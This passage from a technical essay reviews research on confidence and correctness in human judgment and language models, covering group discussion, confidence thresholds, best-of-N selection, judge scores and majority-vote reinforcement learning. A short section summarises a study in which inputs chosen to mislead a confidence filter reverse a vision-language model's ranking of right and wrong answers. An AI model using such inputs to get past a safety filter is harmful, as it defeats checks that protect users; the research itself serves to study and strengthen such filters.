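| Right, where most people were wrong | 34% | 21% | 26% |

Discussion made the students more confident on both kinds of question. On misleading questions where the joint answer was wrong, average confidence rose from 80% to 84%. A second experiment, in which 40 other pairs compared line lengths, showed the same pattern. Discussion had no significant overall benefit in either experiment, because gains on one kind of question roughly offset losses on the other.

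Koriat dropped two of the nine geography questions he had expected to be misleading, because more than half of the students answered them correctly when alone. Selecting questions by their initial results can make initial accuracy look lower than it really was, but accuracy would then tend to rise by chance the second time. Accuracy fell instead, so the selection doesn't explain the decline.

Confidence only partly explains which answers the pairs chose. When two students disagreed on a geography question, they chose the more confident student's answer 65% of the time. The pairs' joint answers were more accurate than the more confident member's on questions that most people got right, and less accurate on questions that most people got wrong. Koriat suggests that the students shared their arguments as well as their confidence, and that on misleading questions most of the arguments that came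 to mind supported the wrong answer.

In these real pairs, on questions that most people answered correctly, the better member was right 86.5% of the time across the two experiments, and the more confident member was right significantly less often. Koriat had not matched these students on accuracy or rescaled their confidence, which may explain why this result differs from his earlier one. A group that knows who its best member is may therefore do better to follow that person than whoever seems most confident.

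Discussion may not do the same harm when people can check the solution to a problem. Koriat cites work by Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014) in which groups working on reasoning problems tended to adopt the right answer if any member had it, even when that member was less confident than the others. The others could see from a good argument that their own answer was wrong. Without a map, no one could demonstrate the answer to the Lima and Miami question in this way.

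### When confident people select themselves

In markets and committees, confident people gain influence by betting more, bidding higher or insisting on a vote. Economists have often hoped that this self-selection filters out errors in reasoning. Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2023) tested the idea in *Confidence, Self-Selection and Bias in the Aggregate*, using experimental betting markets, auctions and committees. Self-selection greatly reduced some errors, had no effect on others and made a few worse. Much of the variation depended on whether the people who reasoned correctly about a problem were more confident than those who made the error.

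Suppose 40% of traders in a market reason correctly and 60% make the same mistake. If everyone bets the same amount, 40% of the money is behind the right answer. If the correct traders are more confident and bet twice as much, their share rises to 57%. If the mistaken traders bet twice as much, it falls to 25%. The market therefore filters out an error only when the people who make it feel less sure than those who reason correctly.

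### Representative questions

One could object that misleading questions are rare and that psychologists sought them out. Gerd Gigerenzer and other proponents of the ecological approach, which studies how judgment fits the environment where people learned it, hold roughly this view. For example, people may guess that a city is large because it has a famous football team, and that cue usually works. If experimenters draw questions at random from a natural class, such as all pairs of large cities, the cues should mostly point to the right answer, and confidence should be a good guide to correctness.

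In one of Gigerenzer's experiments, people answered 53% of informally chosen questions correctly and 72% of representative ones, and their overconfidence disappeared on the representative set. Koriat accepts these findings in *When Reality Is Out of Focus* (2018), but argues that representative questions make people look as though they can tell right answers from wrong ones, when they can only tell popular answers from unpopular ones. The two abilities give similar results as long as most people are right.

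He compiled 16 experiments on general knowledge, perception, memory and predictions of other people's choices. In all 16, participants were more confident in right answers than wrong ones on ordinary items, and the reverse was true on misleading items. Eleven of the experiments came from his own laboratory and five from two other research groups, so the pattern is unlikely to be an artifact of his methods.

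Two of the 16 experiments don't fit the consensuality principle neatly. In both, people studied lists of related words and later judged whether certain words had been on them. The misleading words were closely related to a list but had not been on it. On average, people correctly rejected these words 56–57% of the time, but they were more confident when they wrongly accepted them. A false memory can apparently be more convincing than a correct rejection even when it is less common.

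Koriat then gave 120 students a new set of 62 ordinary and 62 misleading questions with majorities of about the same size. The AUROC of their confidence was 0.600 on the ordinary questions, 0.432 on the misleading ones and 0.516 on all 124. When he scored the popular answer as "correct" on every question, the overall AUROC rose to 0.591. It was 0.674 for his questions about European countries, which he had drawn at random.

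On questions where 69% of people choose the popular answer, as they did here on average, the self-consistency model with samples of seven would give an AUROC of 0.63 if that answer is right and 0.37 if it is wrong. Both observed values are closer to 0.5, and the value for misleading questions is further from its prediction. The comparison is rough because the model describes different people answering one question, while Koriat's values describe one person answering many. But it again suggests that confidence contains a little information about truth beyond popularity.

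#### How many misleading questions are too many

Whether to choose by confidence therefore depends on how common misleading questions are. In the experiments with lines and shapes, taking the more confident member's answer gained 3.4 percentage points over the better member on ordinary questions and lost 6.7 points on misleading ones. If a share $w$ of the questions is misleading, the net gain in points is

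$$3.4\,(1-w) - 6.7\,w$$

The gain is positive as long as fewer than about a third of the questions are misleading. On about one in ten of the questions about European countries (9 of 87 on area and 8 of 80 on population), the people who were wrong were more confident than those who were right. With $w = 0.1$, the formula gives a gain of 2.4 points, close to the 2.3 and 3.0 points that Koriat observed.

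The ecological argument is a good defence of confidence where experience has been representative. Even then, choosing by confidence improves results on average but reliably worsens them on a group of questions. The defence is also weaker when someone selects the questions for difficulty. People who compile hard tests for language models often look for questions that existing models get wrong, so misleading questions are probably more common in those tests than in everyday use.

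### The surprisingly popular answer

Choosing by confidence would be much safer if we could recognise misleading questions in advance. The psychologist Ralph Hertwig responded to Koriat's 2012 results by asking whether any cues reveal when to follow the most confident person and when the least, according to The Psychologist. Votes and confidence alone cannot always provide such a cue, because a wrong majority can be as large and as confident as a right one.

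Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A Solution to the Single-Question Crowd Wisdom Problem*, avoid this problem by also asking people to predict how others will answer. Their method picks the answer that is more popular than people predicted. One of their example questions is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people say yes because it is a large and famous city. People who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no, but they expect many others to say yes.

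For example, suppose everyone knows that 90% of people would vote yes if Philadelphia were the capital of Pennsylvania and 65% would vote yes if it were not. Everyone starts with a 70% probability that it is the capital, because the city is so well known, and then updates on what they personally remember. By Bayes' rule, yes voters end up 76% confident in their answer and no voters 60% confident in theirs. Philadelphia is not the capital, so the 65% who vote yes are wrong but more confident than the minority, as on Koriat's misleading questions.

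A person who gives a probability $P$ to Philadelphia being the capital should predict this share of yes votes:

$$0.90\,P + 0.65\,(1-P)$$

Yes voters have $P = 0.76$ and predict 84%. No voters have $P = 0.40$ and predict 75%.

| | Philadelphia is not the capital | Philadelphia is the capital |
|---|---|---|
| Actual yes votes | 65% | 90% |
| Average predicted yes votes | 81% | 83% |
| Answer more popular than predicted | No | Yes |

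The method gives the right answer in both cases. Every prediction is a weighted average of 65% and 90%, so the average prediction lies between them. The actual vote is at one end of that range, so there are fewer yes votes than predicted if the truth is no, and more if it is yes. The voters' confidence is the same in both cases, at 76% and 60%.

Prelec and his colleagues proved that the method works for questions with two options if enough people answer and all reason in this way from shared assumptions. In their tests, which included questions about state capitals, artwork prices and skin lesion diagnoses, the method made fewer errors overall than majority voting or weighting votes by confidence.

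The method can recover a minority's right answer only if some people have information that others lack and enough people anticipate the popular mistake. If the no voters were only guessing, the vote would be the same whether or not Philadelphia was the capital, so the method would have no difference to detect. It can also fail if people assume that others think as they do. Suppose 65% still vote yes and predict 75% yes votes, but the no voters predict only 40%. The average prediction is 63%, slightly below the actual 65%, so the method wrongly picks yes.

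## Selecting answers by confidence

The simplest way to select answers by confidence is to withhold every answer whose margin is below a threshold, and perhaps pass those questions to a person. The remaining answers are usually more accurate on average, but on questions the model tends to get wrong, they can be less accurate than the full set of answers to those questions.

### What a threshold does to accuracy

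Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, worked out when a higher threshold helps. For a question with two options, they use a signed margin equal in size to half the log-probability margin. With a threshold $\tau$, the model gives a right answer if the signed margin is at least $\tau$, a wrong answer if it is $-\tau$ or lower, and no answer in between. If $F(x)$ is the share of signed margins at or below $x$, the accuracy of the answers given is

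$$A(\tau) = \frac{1-F(\tau)}{F(-\tau)+1-F(\tau)}$$

The theorem assumes that the distribution of signed margins is symmetric around its mean $\mu$ and left-log-concave, meaning that the logarithm of $F$ is concave below the mean. If we move left from the mean in equal steps, each step shrinks $F$ by at least as large a factor as the step before. Normal distributions satisfy both assumptions. Under these conditions, raising the threshold raises accuracy if accuracy without a threshold is at least one half, and lowers it otherwise.

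We can see why from the odds that an accepted answer is right. By symmetry, $1-F(\tau)$ equals $F(2\mu-\tau)$, so the odds are

$$\frac{F(2\mu-\tau)}{F(-\tau)}$$

Raising $\tau$ moves both points to the left by the same amount. If $\mu$ is positive, $-\tau$ is the point further left, so the denominator shrinks by the larger factor and the odds improve. If $\mu$ is negative, the numerator shrinks by the larger factor and the odds get worse. (Left-log-concavity covers only points below the mean, but symmetry extends the argument to points above it.)

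Suppose 90% of the questions come from a group whose signed margins are normally distributed with mean 1, and 10% from a group with mean −0.5. Both distributions have a standard deviation of 1.

| Threshold | Share of all questions answered | Accuracy, large group | Accuracy, small group | Accuracy, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 84% | 31% | 79% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 91% | 24% | 85% |
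| 1 | 51% | 96% | 18% | 90% |
| 2 | 15% | 99% | 9% | 95% |

A threshold of 1 corresponds to a top probability of 88%. The answers that pass it are 90% accurate overall, so the model looks well calibrated to anyone who sees only the last column. But only 18% of the passing answers in the small group are right.

The conclusion can fail if the distribution has heavy tails. The Cauchy distribution, for example, is a symmetric bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails. When it is centred on 1, accuracy rises from 75% without a threshold to 77% at a threshold of 1, but falls to 55% at a threshold of 10. Power-law errors cause the same problem.

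The accuracy threshold of one half also doesn't carry over to questions with more than two options. Nearly tied answers to two-option questions are right about half the time if the density of signed margins is continuous at zero. With four options, the right answer may be neither of the two that are nearly tied, so such answers can be right much less often. Withholding them can then raise accuracy on the remaining answers even when the model's overall accuracy is below one half. For example, in Ding's audit GPT-4.1 nano scored below one half overall on GPQA but was more accurate where agreement was high.

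### Groups that a threshold leaves behind

Jones and colleagues tested classifiers on five datasets in which a misleading cue usually accompanies the right label. They divided each dataset into groups by label and cue, and raised the confidence threshold. Average accuracy improved on all five datasets, but results varied for the group with the lowest initial accuracy.

| Dataset | Task | Misleading cue | Accuracy in the worst group as the threshold rose |
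|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Hair colour in photographs | Gender | Fell |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Water or land in the background | Rose, then fell |
| CheXpert-device | Fluid around the lung in X-rays | Chest tube or other device | Rose, then fell |
| CivilComments | Toxic online comments | Mention of Christianity | Mixed |
| MultiNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another | Negation words | Rose slowly |

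Doctors commonly treat fluid around the lung with a chest tube, so a classifier in the X-ray task can learn to recognise tubes instead of fluid. It then does badly on patients who have fluid but no tube. A correct answer matters most for these patients, since many may be undiagnosed and untreated.

On CelebA, the worst group started below 50% accuracy, as the theorem requires for a decline. Waterbirds and CheXpert-device fit the theorem less well. Their worst groups started above 50%, but the distributions of their signed margins were asymmetric, with a longer tail on the left, where confident errors are.

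A confidence threshold can also widen the accuracy gap between groups while helping all of them. On MultiNLI, answering only half the questions raised the worst group's accuracy from 65% to 75% and the second-worst group's from 77% to 95%, so the gap between them grew from 12 to 20 percentage points.

To measure this effect, Jones and colleagues imagined a selection that keeps the same total numbers of right and wrong answers but picks them at random, regardless of group. Nobody could use this selection in practice, because it requires knowing which answers are right. In the example with two normal distributions, it would raise the small group's accuracy from 31% to 52%, whereas the threshold of 1 lowers it to 18%. The real classifiers also did substantially worse for their worst groups than this selection would.

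Jones and colleagues largely fixed the problem by retraining the classifiers to minimise the training loss of whichever group had the highest loss, which made the groups' initial accuracies more similar. Raising the threshold then improved the worst group's accuracy on all five datasets. However, the retraining requires group labels, and developers often don't know in advance which cue will mislead a model.

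### Setting a threshold from labelled examples

Suppose we want at least 90% of the accepted answers to be right, and we use questions with known answers to choose a confidence threshold. Picking the lowest threshold at which 90% of the labelled answers above it are right can be unreliable. Accuracy need not rise steadily with the threshold, so it can cross 90% several times, and the lowest crossing may be due to luck in a small sample.

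A more careful procedure, called Learn then Test, starts at a strict threshold and lowers it in steps. At each step, we calculate an upper bound, at 90% confidence, on the error rate of accepted answers, and we stop before the bound exceeds 10%. If 5 of 100 accepted answers are wrong, the bound is 9.1%, so we can continue. If only 10 answers are accepted, the bound is 21% even when all of them are correct, which is too high. Getting the bound below 10% takes at least 22 accepted answers with no errors, so the starting threshold must be low enough for at least 22 labelled answers to pass.

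The procedure stops at the first failure because trying every threshold and keeping the lowest that passes would make it more likely that the chosen threshold passed by chance. The procedure guarantees that, with a probability we choose in advance, the labelled sample leads to a threshold with the required accuracy. It makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution of signed margins.

The obvious method often works nearly as well, and it withholds fewer answers. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, proved that its reliability depends on how stable the threshold is. Let $\alpha$ be the permitted error rate and $n$ the number of labelled examples. Add one more example, and let $K$ be the largest shift in the threshold that removing any single example can cause, counted in positions on the list of examples ranked by confidence. The accuracy of accepted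 answers, averaged over possible samples, is then at least

$$1-\alpha-\frac{2\max(\alpha,\,1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}[K]}{n+1}$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$ and 1,000 labelled examples, an average shift of three positions reduces accuracy by at most half a percentage point, so the guaranteed accuracy is 89.5%. An average shift of 100 positions would lower the guarantee to 72%. Large shifts occur when the error rate stays close to $\alpha$ over a wide range of thresholds, because removing one example can then change which thresholds pass. This is more likely when confidence ranks answers poorly.

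Angelopoulos tested the method on ImageNet photographs, using 1,000 labelled images and a target accuracy of 90%. The estimated penalty for instability was 0.6 percentage points. Accuracy was just below 90% without a correction and just above it with one. Learn then Test was much more conservative, and its thresholds varied more from sample to sample. This is partly because its guarantee is stronger and holds for most individual samples, not just on average.

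Both guarantees assume that the labelled examples and the new questions come from the same population. They no longer apply if users start asking harder questions, or questions about a topic on which the model's answers repeat a common misconception. They also cover only the population as a whole. In the example with two normal distributions, the threshold of 1 gives almost exactly 90% accuracy overall, so it would just about meet the target even though accuracy in the small group is 18%.

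If we can tell which group a new question belongs to, we can set a separate threshold for each group. But no threshold would achieve 90% accuracy in the small group, because its accuracy starts below 90% and only falls as the threshold rises. The safe choice would be to withhold all answers to that group's questions.

The labelled answers must also come from the same procedure as the new ones. If we set a threshold using one answer per question and then apply it to the most confident of ten, we are likely to accept too many errors, because choosing the answer with the largest margin raises the margins of accepted wrong answers as well as right ones.

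### Choosing among several answers

We can also use confidence scores for best-of-N selection. This requires no separate reward model and, unlike selection by agreement, no way of deciding whether two answers are the same. However, as the three-level example showed, drawing more samples can eventually make the chosen answer worse.

Kang and colleagues' self-certainty is one such score. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Reasoning or Fluency?*, compared it with two simpler signals, the average log-probability of the tokens in a response and the average entropy. They sampled ten responses per question from each of three small models, using questions from five benchmarks: MATH-500 and the easier, school-level GSM8K for mathematics, LogiQA and AR-LSAT for logic, and GPQA for science. The table gives the average accuracy of the chosen responses over the five benchmarks.

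| Signal used to choose | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Phi-3.5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | 83.4% | 47.1% | 45.2% |
| Log-probability | 81.1% | 45.2% | 45.6% |
| Entropy | 80.9% | 45.8% | 44.3% |

Self-certainty was the best signal for Qwen and Llama, and close to the best for Phi. For Qwen, most of its advantage came from GPQA and AR-LSAT. Selecting by self-certainty gave the right answer on 61.1% of GPQA questions, compared with 56.6% for log-probability, and on 85.7% of AR-LSAT questions, compared with 81.7%.

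These numbers compare the signals with each other, but not with picking a response at random. Kim and Kim give that baseline for Phi on GPQA, where a random response was right 23.9% of the time and the response chosen by self-certainty was right 29.3% of the time. That is a useful improvement for a score that takes almost no compute, though on 198 questions it amounts to only about 11 more right answers.

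Confidence can also be used to discard poor responses instead of selecting a single one. Kim and Kim describe a method by Fu and colleagues (2025) that filters chains of reasoning by the negative average log-probability of the few most likely tokens at each step. This score is high when the tokens after the most likely one have low probabilities, so it behaves much like a margin. For the two most likely tokens, probabilities of 0.62 and 0.30 give a score of 0.84, and probabilities of 0.90 and 0.05 give 1.55. Filtering should be less sensitive than best-of-N selection to one wrong response with an extreme score, because the other responses that pass still count.

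### Confidence without the chain of reasoning

A high confidence score for a chain of reasoning could mean that each step follows from the one before, or just that each sentence looks plausible by itself. Kim and Kim tried to distinguish between these explanations by disrupting the connections between steps before calculating the scores. The candidate responses and their final answers stayed the same, so only the choice among them could change.

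They disrupted the connections in several ways. They scored each step separately, showing the model the question but none of the earlier steps, and in a harsher version they removed the question too. They also shuffled the sentences. In another test, they calculated the scores with a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, which can recognise fluent text but has little ability to follow a long argument.

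The paper claims that these disruptions reduced accuracy by less than 1% on average. But its main results, which average the three confidence signals over the five benchmarks, show larger losses.

| How the scores were calculated | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Phi-3.5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normally | 51.8% | 32.0% | 32.3% |
| Each step separately | 50.0% | 29.7% | 32.1% |
| Each step separately, without the question | 49.4% | 28.4% | 32.1% |
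| On shuffled sentences | 50.1% | 30.1% | 34.6% |
| By the small model | 46.7% | 28.3% | 30.7% |

Averaged over the three models, shuffling lowered accuracy by 0.5 percentage points, scoring steps separately by about 1.5, removing the question by 2.1, and using the small model by 3.5. Only the shuffling result is consistent with the claim, and that is because Phi did better on shuffled text. The largest drops were on GPQA, where Qwen's accuracy fell from 52.0% to 45.5% when the steps were scored separately and to 32.8% with the small model.

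However, these results conflict with the detailed results in the paper's appendix, which are the source of the earlier comparison of signals. Qwen answered only 36% of the school-level GSM8K problems correctly in the main results, but about 96% in the appendix. The higher figure is much more believable, because Qwen got 96% on the harder MATH-500 in both sets of results. An error in grading or extracting answers may have affected the main results, but Kim and Kim don't explain the difference.

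In the appendix, the small model lowered Qwen's accuracy on GPQA by at most 2.5 points, not 19. The average loss over all models, benchmarks and signals was 1.6 points with the small model and 1.2 with shuffled sentences. So the 19-point drop on GPQA is probably not real, but the claimed loss of less than 1% is still too low.

A small loss could still be a large part of the benefit of selection. If a random response were right 50% of the time and the most confident one 52%, a disruption that lowered the second figure by one point would remove half the benefit. Judging how much the connections between steps matter would therefore require a random baseline for every model and benchmark. For Phi on GPQA, accuracy with normal scores was 21.7% in the main results, below the random baseline of 23.9%, so selection had no benefit for a disruption to remove.

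Kim and Kim conclude that confidence mostly measures surface fluency and how common a text is. The evidence is mixed. Shuffling the sentences hardly changed self-certainty's average accuracy for Qwen (83.4% to 83.1%), so it doesn't seem to depend much on the order of the argument. But when the small model calculated the scores, accuracy fell to 79.4%, and self-certainty lost its advantage over log-probability (79.2%) and entropy (79.6%). If only fluency mattered, a small model that recognises fluent text should have done about as well. Self-certainty may partly reflect how plausible each statement is to a knowledgeable model, regardless of where it appears, which would explain both results.

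Kim and Kim ran two further tests on Qwen's solutions to MATH-500. In one, they had another model paraphrase every step, which lowered accuracy by 0.2 points, or one problem out of 500. In the other, they scored only the first part of each solution, which also made little difference. These tests are less informative because Qwen was already right on about 96% of the problems, so most of the choices were between responses that were all correct.

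The paper also proposes a new score, the normal score minus half the score calculated without connections, so that more of what remains should depend on the reasoning. It reports a 0.39-point improvement over self-certainty, but its table shows the new score slightly behind on all five benchmarks, averaging 57.9% against 58.6%. Nobody has yet shown that this correction helps choose better answers.

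### Ranking across questions and within one

Xia and colleagues' simulation showed that a signal of difficulty could look good in data pooled from many questions but be useless for choosing between answers to the same question. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured how far real scores fall short in this way, using scores from a separate language model acting as a judge.

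The main experiment used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. Each prompt had four responses, and GPT-5 scored each one from 0 to 100. Landesberg compared these scores with reference labels for quality. The correlation was 0.47 across all responses but only 0.27 within a prompt, after subtracting each prompt's average from both the scores and the labels.

Choosing the response that the judge scored highest gave only 21% of the possible gain. Landesberg calculates this percentage by dividing the improvement over a random response by the improvement from always choosing the best one. The judge picked the best of four responses 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for a random choice.

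To see why the overall correlation is so much higher, we can split it into two parts. Let $v_S$ and $v_O$ be the shares of the variance in scores and in reference labels that come from differences between prompts. Then

$$r = \sqrt{v_S v_O}\;r_{\text{between}} + \sqrt{(1-v_S)(1-v_O)}\;r_{\text{within}}$$

Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the labels. The second term is therefore 0.22 × 0.27, or about 0.06, and the remaining 0.41 comes from differences between prompts. Even if the judge could not tell apart two responses to the same prompt, the overall correlation would still be 0.41, which many people would consider high enough to start using the judge to select responses.

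The correlation between score and target within a prompt is a much better guide. In the normal model of an imperfect score, choosing the answer with the highest score achieves a share of the possible gain equal to that correlation. The share was 71% when noise made up half the score's variance. Landesberg's results for five other judges, on 500 of the prompts, follow this rule surprisingly closely.

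| Judge | Correlation, all responses | Correlation within a prompt | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 48% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 24% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 19% |

Claude Sonnet 4 had a higher overall correlation than GPT-4.1 mini but a lower one within prompts. It still achieved slightly more of the gain, so within-prompt correlation is only an approximate guide to how well selection works. Selection can work well when a judge is good at comparing responses to the same prompt, as GPT-5.2 was.

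Easy comparisons can make a judge look better than it is. When Landesberg added one deliberately unhelpful response to each prompt, the correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and the share of the possible gain rose from 21% to 67%, although the judge had not become better at choosing among the original four. A test of a confidence score should therefore use candidates as similar to each other as those the score will be used to choose among in practice.

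Recalibrating the scores didn't help either. A correction that preserved their order increased the overall correlation by about 23% on average, but hardly changed the share of the possible gain. Such a correction doesn't change how the answers to a prompt are ranked, except where it creates ties.

Part of the GPT-5 judge's weakness came from coarse scores. It used only about 20 values, so two responses to the same prompt received identical scores 67% of the time, and the choice between them was random. When Landesberg asked the judge to compare two responses directly, ties fell from 60% to 4% in a set of 7,000 pairs, and the share of the possible gain it captured rose from 21% to 61%. Some of those pairs were very easy, which inflates both shares. Direct comparison also did worse than separate scores in a stricter test with four responses and limited computation.

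Confidence margins calculated from token probabilities are rarely tied, but levels of agreement among a few samples can be. Stated confidence may also produce ties, as the judge's scores do, because models tend to repeat a few round numbers.

Landesberg's scores differ from a model's confidence in its own answers, and the reference labels measure quality on a scale, not correctness, so the 21% figure doesn't measure how well selecting answers by self-certainty works. For Iyengar's scores of attempted software fixes, the difference between pooled and within-task ranking was small. Kim and Kim's ten scored responses per question would allow the same comparison for self-certainty.

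The main experiment also compared responses from different models and system prompts, which probably differ more than repeated samples from one model. In a trial with 24 prompts, Landesberg took all four responses from the same model, as people usually do in best-of-N selection. The overall correlation was 0.70, but the judge achieved only 2% of the possible gain. The exact figure is unreliable with so few prompts, but the trial shows that a high overall correlation can accompany almost no improvement where people most often use these scores.

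### Inputs chosen to mislead the filter

In the cases so far, nobody was trying to make the confidence score fail. Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, studied deliberate attempts to do so in models that answer questions about images. Inputs chosen to move a model's confidence could reverse its ranking of right and wrong answers, even though the answers stayed the same. Filtering answers by this confidence could make the system less accurate than accepting every answer.

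This is an example of adversarial Goodhart. It also violates the assumption behind the threshold guarantees, because labelled examples collected under normal conditions don't represent inputs chosen to defeat the filter. A second model that checked the answers was more robust only while the adversary had no access to it. The results weaken the case for confidence as a security measure, but they concern deliberate manipulation and don't suggest that a filter is worse than nothing in ordinary use.

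### Selecting examples for a prompt

Selection can also affect later answers if a model's earlier answers become examples in its next prompt. *Confidence and Correctness Are Indistinguishable to a Prompted Model on Multimodal Geometry* (2026) tested this on plane-geometry problems with diagrams. One version filled each new prompt with the examples about which the model had been most confident, while the other used examples it had answered correctly. Claude Haiku and Pixtral-12B each went through four rounds of both versions without any training.

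The choice of examples made no statistically detectable difference to accuracy, calibration, confidence in wrong answers or how often the models declined to answer. Perhaps the most confident answers were mostly correct, so both versions used similar examples. A few examples in a prompt may also have little influence on how a model solves geometry problems, however they are selected. A null result with two models can't rule out a small effect, or a larger one over many more rounds.

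The models differed much more clearly in their average confidence in wrong answers, which was 0.70 for Claude Haiku and 0.94 for Pixtral, even though their accuracy was almost the same. Correct examples did not lower this confidence. The paper concludes that overconfidence in errors is a property of the model and not of the task. The comparison supports the claim about models, but an experiment on one kind of problem can't show that the task doesn't matter.

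## Rewarding a model for being confident

Unlike selecting answers by confidence, training on confidence changes the model and therefore how it answers every later question. The usual training method is reinforcement learning. The model writes several responses to a question, a reward function scores each response, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-reward responses more likely. For mathematics problems, the reward is often 1 if the final answer matches an answer key and 0 otherwise.

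Many researchers train models with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each question, GRPO takes the rewards of several responses, subtracts their average from each reward, and divides the result by their standard deviation. If six of eight responses earn 1 and the other two earn 0, the adjusted rewards are +0.58 for the six and −1.73 for the two. If all eight earn the same reward, every adjusted reward is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

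Answer keys are expensive, and for some questions nobody can write one. In 2025, several research groups therefore replaced answer keys with intrinsic rewards, which depend only on the model's own outputs.

| Intrinsic reward | Response that earns the most |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | One whose final answer is the most common among the sampled responses |
| Self-certainty | One whose next-token probabilities are furthest from uniform on average |
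| Low entropy | One with the lowest average entropy per token |
| Average log-probability | One whose tokens have the highest log-probability on average |
| Probability | One that is most probable as a whole |
| Top-two gap | One with the widest average gap between the two likeliest tokens of the final answer |

Zuo and colleagues proposed the majority-vote reward under the name "test-time reinforcement learning" (TTRL). Other groups reported gains from rewarding self-certainty (Zhao and colleagues, *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*) and low entropy (*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning* and *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*).

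*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compared the first five rewards in the table and found that majority voting at first matched or even beat training with an answer key. It did not test the top-two gap, the reward used in *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback*, so its evidence on margins is indirect.

An early gain does not prove that the model learned anything about correctness from the confidence reward. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) cites findings that random or incorrect rewards sometimes work as well as correct ones. Some of the improvement may come from learning the expected answer format, which almost any reward could encourage.

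### Multiplying the odds

He et al. worked out how the majority-vote reward changes a model. They assume training maximises the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model. The penalty is $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The known solution is to multiply the reference model's probability of each response $y$ by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$, where $r(y)$ is the response's reward, and rescale the results so that they add up to one.

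Let $p$ be the probability that a response gives the majority answer, which here means the most common answer even if its share is below one half. Responses with that answer earn 1, so their probabilities grow by a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$ before rescaling. All other responses earn 0 and keep their weight. The new probability of the majority answer is therefore

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + (1-p)}$$

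The probability of any other answer, $1-p'$, has the same denominator, with $1-p$ on top. Dividing one by the other gives the odds:

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Each full update multiplies the odds of the majority answer by the same constant. If the constant is 2 and 60% of responses initially give the majority answer, the odds go from 1.5 to 3, 6 and 12 over three updates.

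| Full updates | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy if the majority answer is right | 60% | 75% | 86% | 92% |
| Accuracy if it is wrong and every other response is right | 40% | 25% | 14% | 8% |

The calculation never uses the right answer. The reward comes from the model's own votes, so it adds no new evidence. By Bayes' rule, doubling the odds would require evidence that is twice as likely to appear if the majority answer is right as if it is wrong.

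Real training steps cover only a small part of a full update. When He and colleagues used the penalty, they set $\beta$ to 0.005. This makes the constant $e^{200}$, so one full update would make the model practically certain. Their default runs had no penalty. The formula therefore gives the direction of training, but the speed depends mostly on other settings, such as the learning rate.

### The sharpening theorem

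Sharpening means moving a model's probability towards the answers it already prefers. He and colleagues proved that majority-vote training sharpens a model completely if two assumptions hold:

- The majority answer to the question never changes.
- Every training step covers at least a fixed fraction $\eta$ of a full update.

The share of the majority answer then converges to 100%. Once the remaining share is small, each step multiplies it by at most about

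$$1-\eta\left(1-e^{-1/\beta}\right)$$

If a full update doubles the odds and each step covers a tenth of that update, each step multiplies the remaining share by 0.95, so the share halves about every 14 steps.

The theorem in the main text requires only that the majority's share rise at every step. That is too weak, because the share could rise from 60% to 65%, then to 67.5%, with each increase half the previous one, and never pass 70%. The proof in the appendix avoids this problem by using the fixed fraction.

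The derivation also measures the penalty from the current model at each step. If it always measured the penalty from the original model, the odds could double only once in the example, and the majority's share would stop at 75%. With $\beta$ as small as 0.005, this limit makes no practical difference.

He et al. checked the theorem by training on each of four mathematics problems separately, with 1,024 responses per step. The most common answer to each problem started with 7% to 15% of the responses and had 98.5% to 99.8% after 50 steps. In all four cases, the same answer remained the most common throughout.

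Most of the other runs used eight responses per question, which makes a stable majority less likely. The least popular of the four majority answers had a share of 6.6%, so a sample of eight would contain it only 42% of the time, and another answer would often win the vote.

For the other rewards, He and colleagues only sketch a proof. The proof requires that more probable responses earn higher rewards, which need not be true when the reward is an average over tokens. A response of 10 tokens, each with probability 0.9, has an overall probability of 35%. A response of 100 tokens, each with probability 0.95, has only a 0.6% probability, but its average log-probability is higher. An averaged reward can therefore favour responses that the model would rarely write, so training on it can do more than sharpen the model's existing preferences.

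### Why a plateau is not a collapse

The theorem, applied to each question separately, predicts that accuracy will level off. A model that always gives its initial majority answer is exactly as accurate as the initial majority vote.

Suppose a model is tested on 100 questions. On 60 of them, it is right 70% of the time. On the other 40, it is right 20% of the time and usually gives the same wrong answer. Its average accuracy is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 50%. Complete sharpening makes it right every time on the 60 questions and wrong every time on the 40, so accuracy rises to 60% and stays there. The untrained model could also reach 60% if we sampled many responses to each question and took the most common answer, but the trained model needs only one response per question.

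He et al. link collapse to confidence that doesn't match correctness, but under the theorem's assumptions such a mismatch only lowers the plateau. For accuracy on the training questions to fall below that of the initial majority vote, the majority answers have to get worse. This can happen because the model uses the same parameters for every question, so training on one question can change its answers to others.

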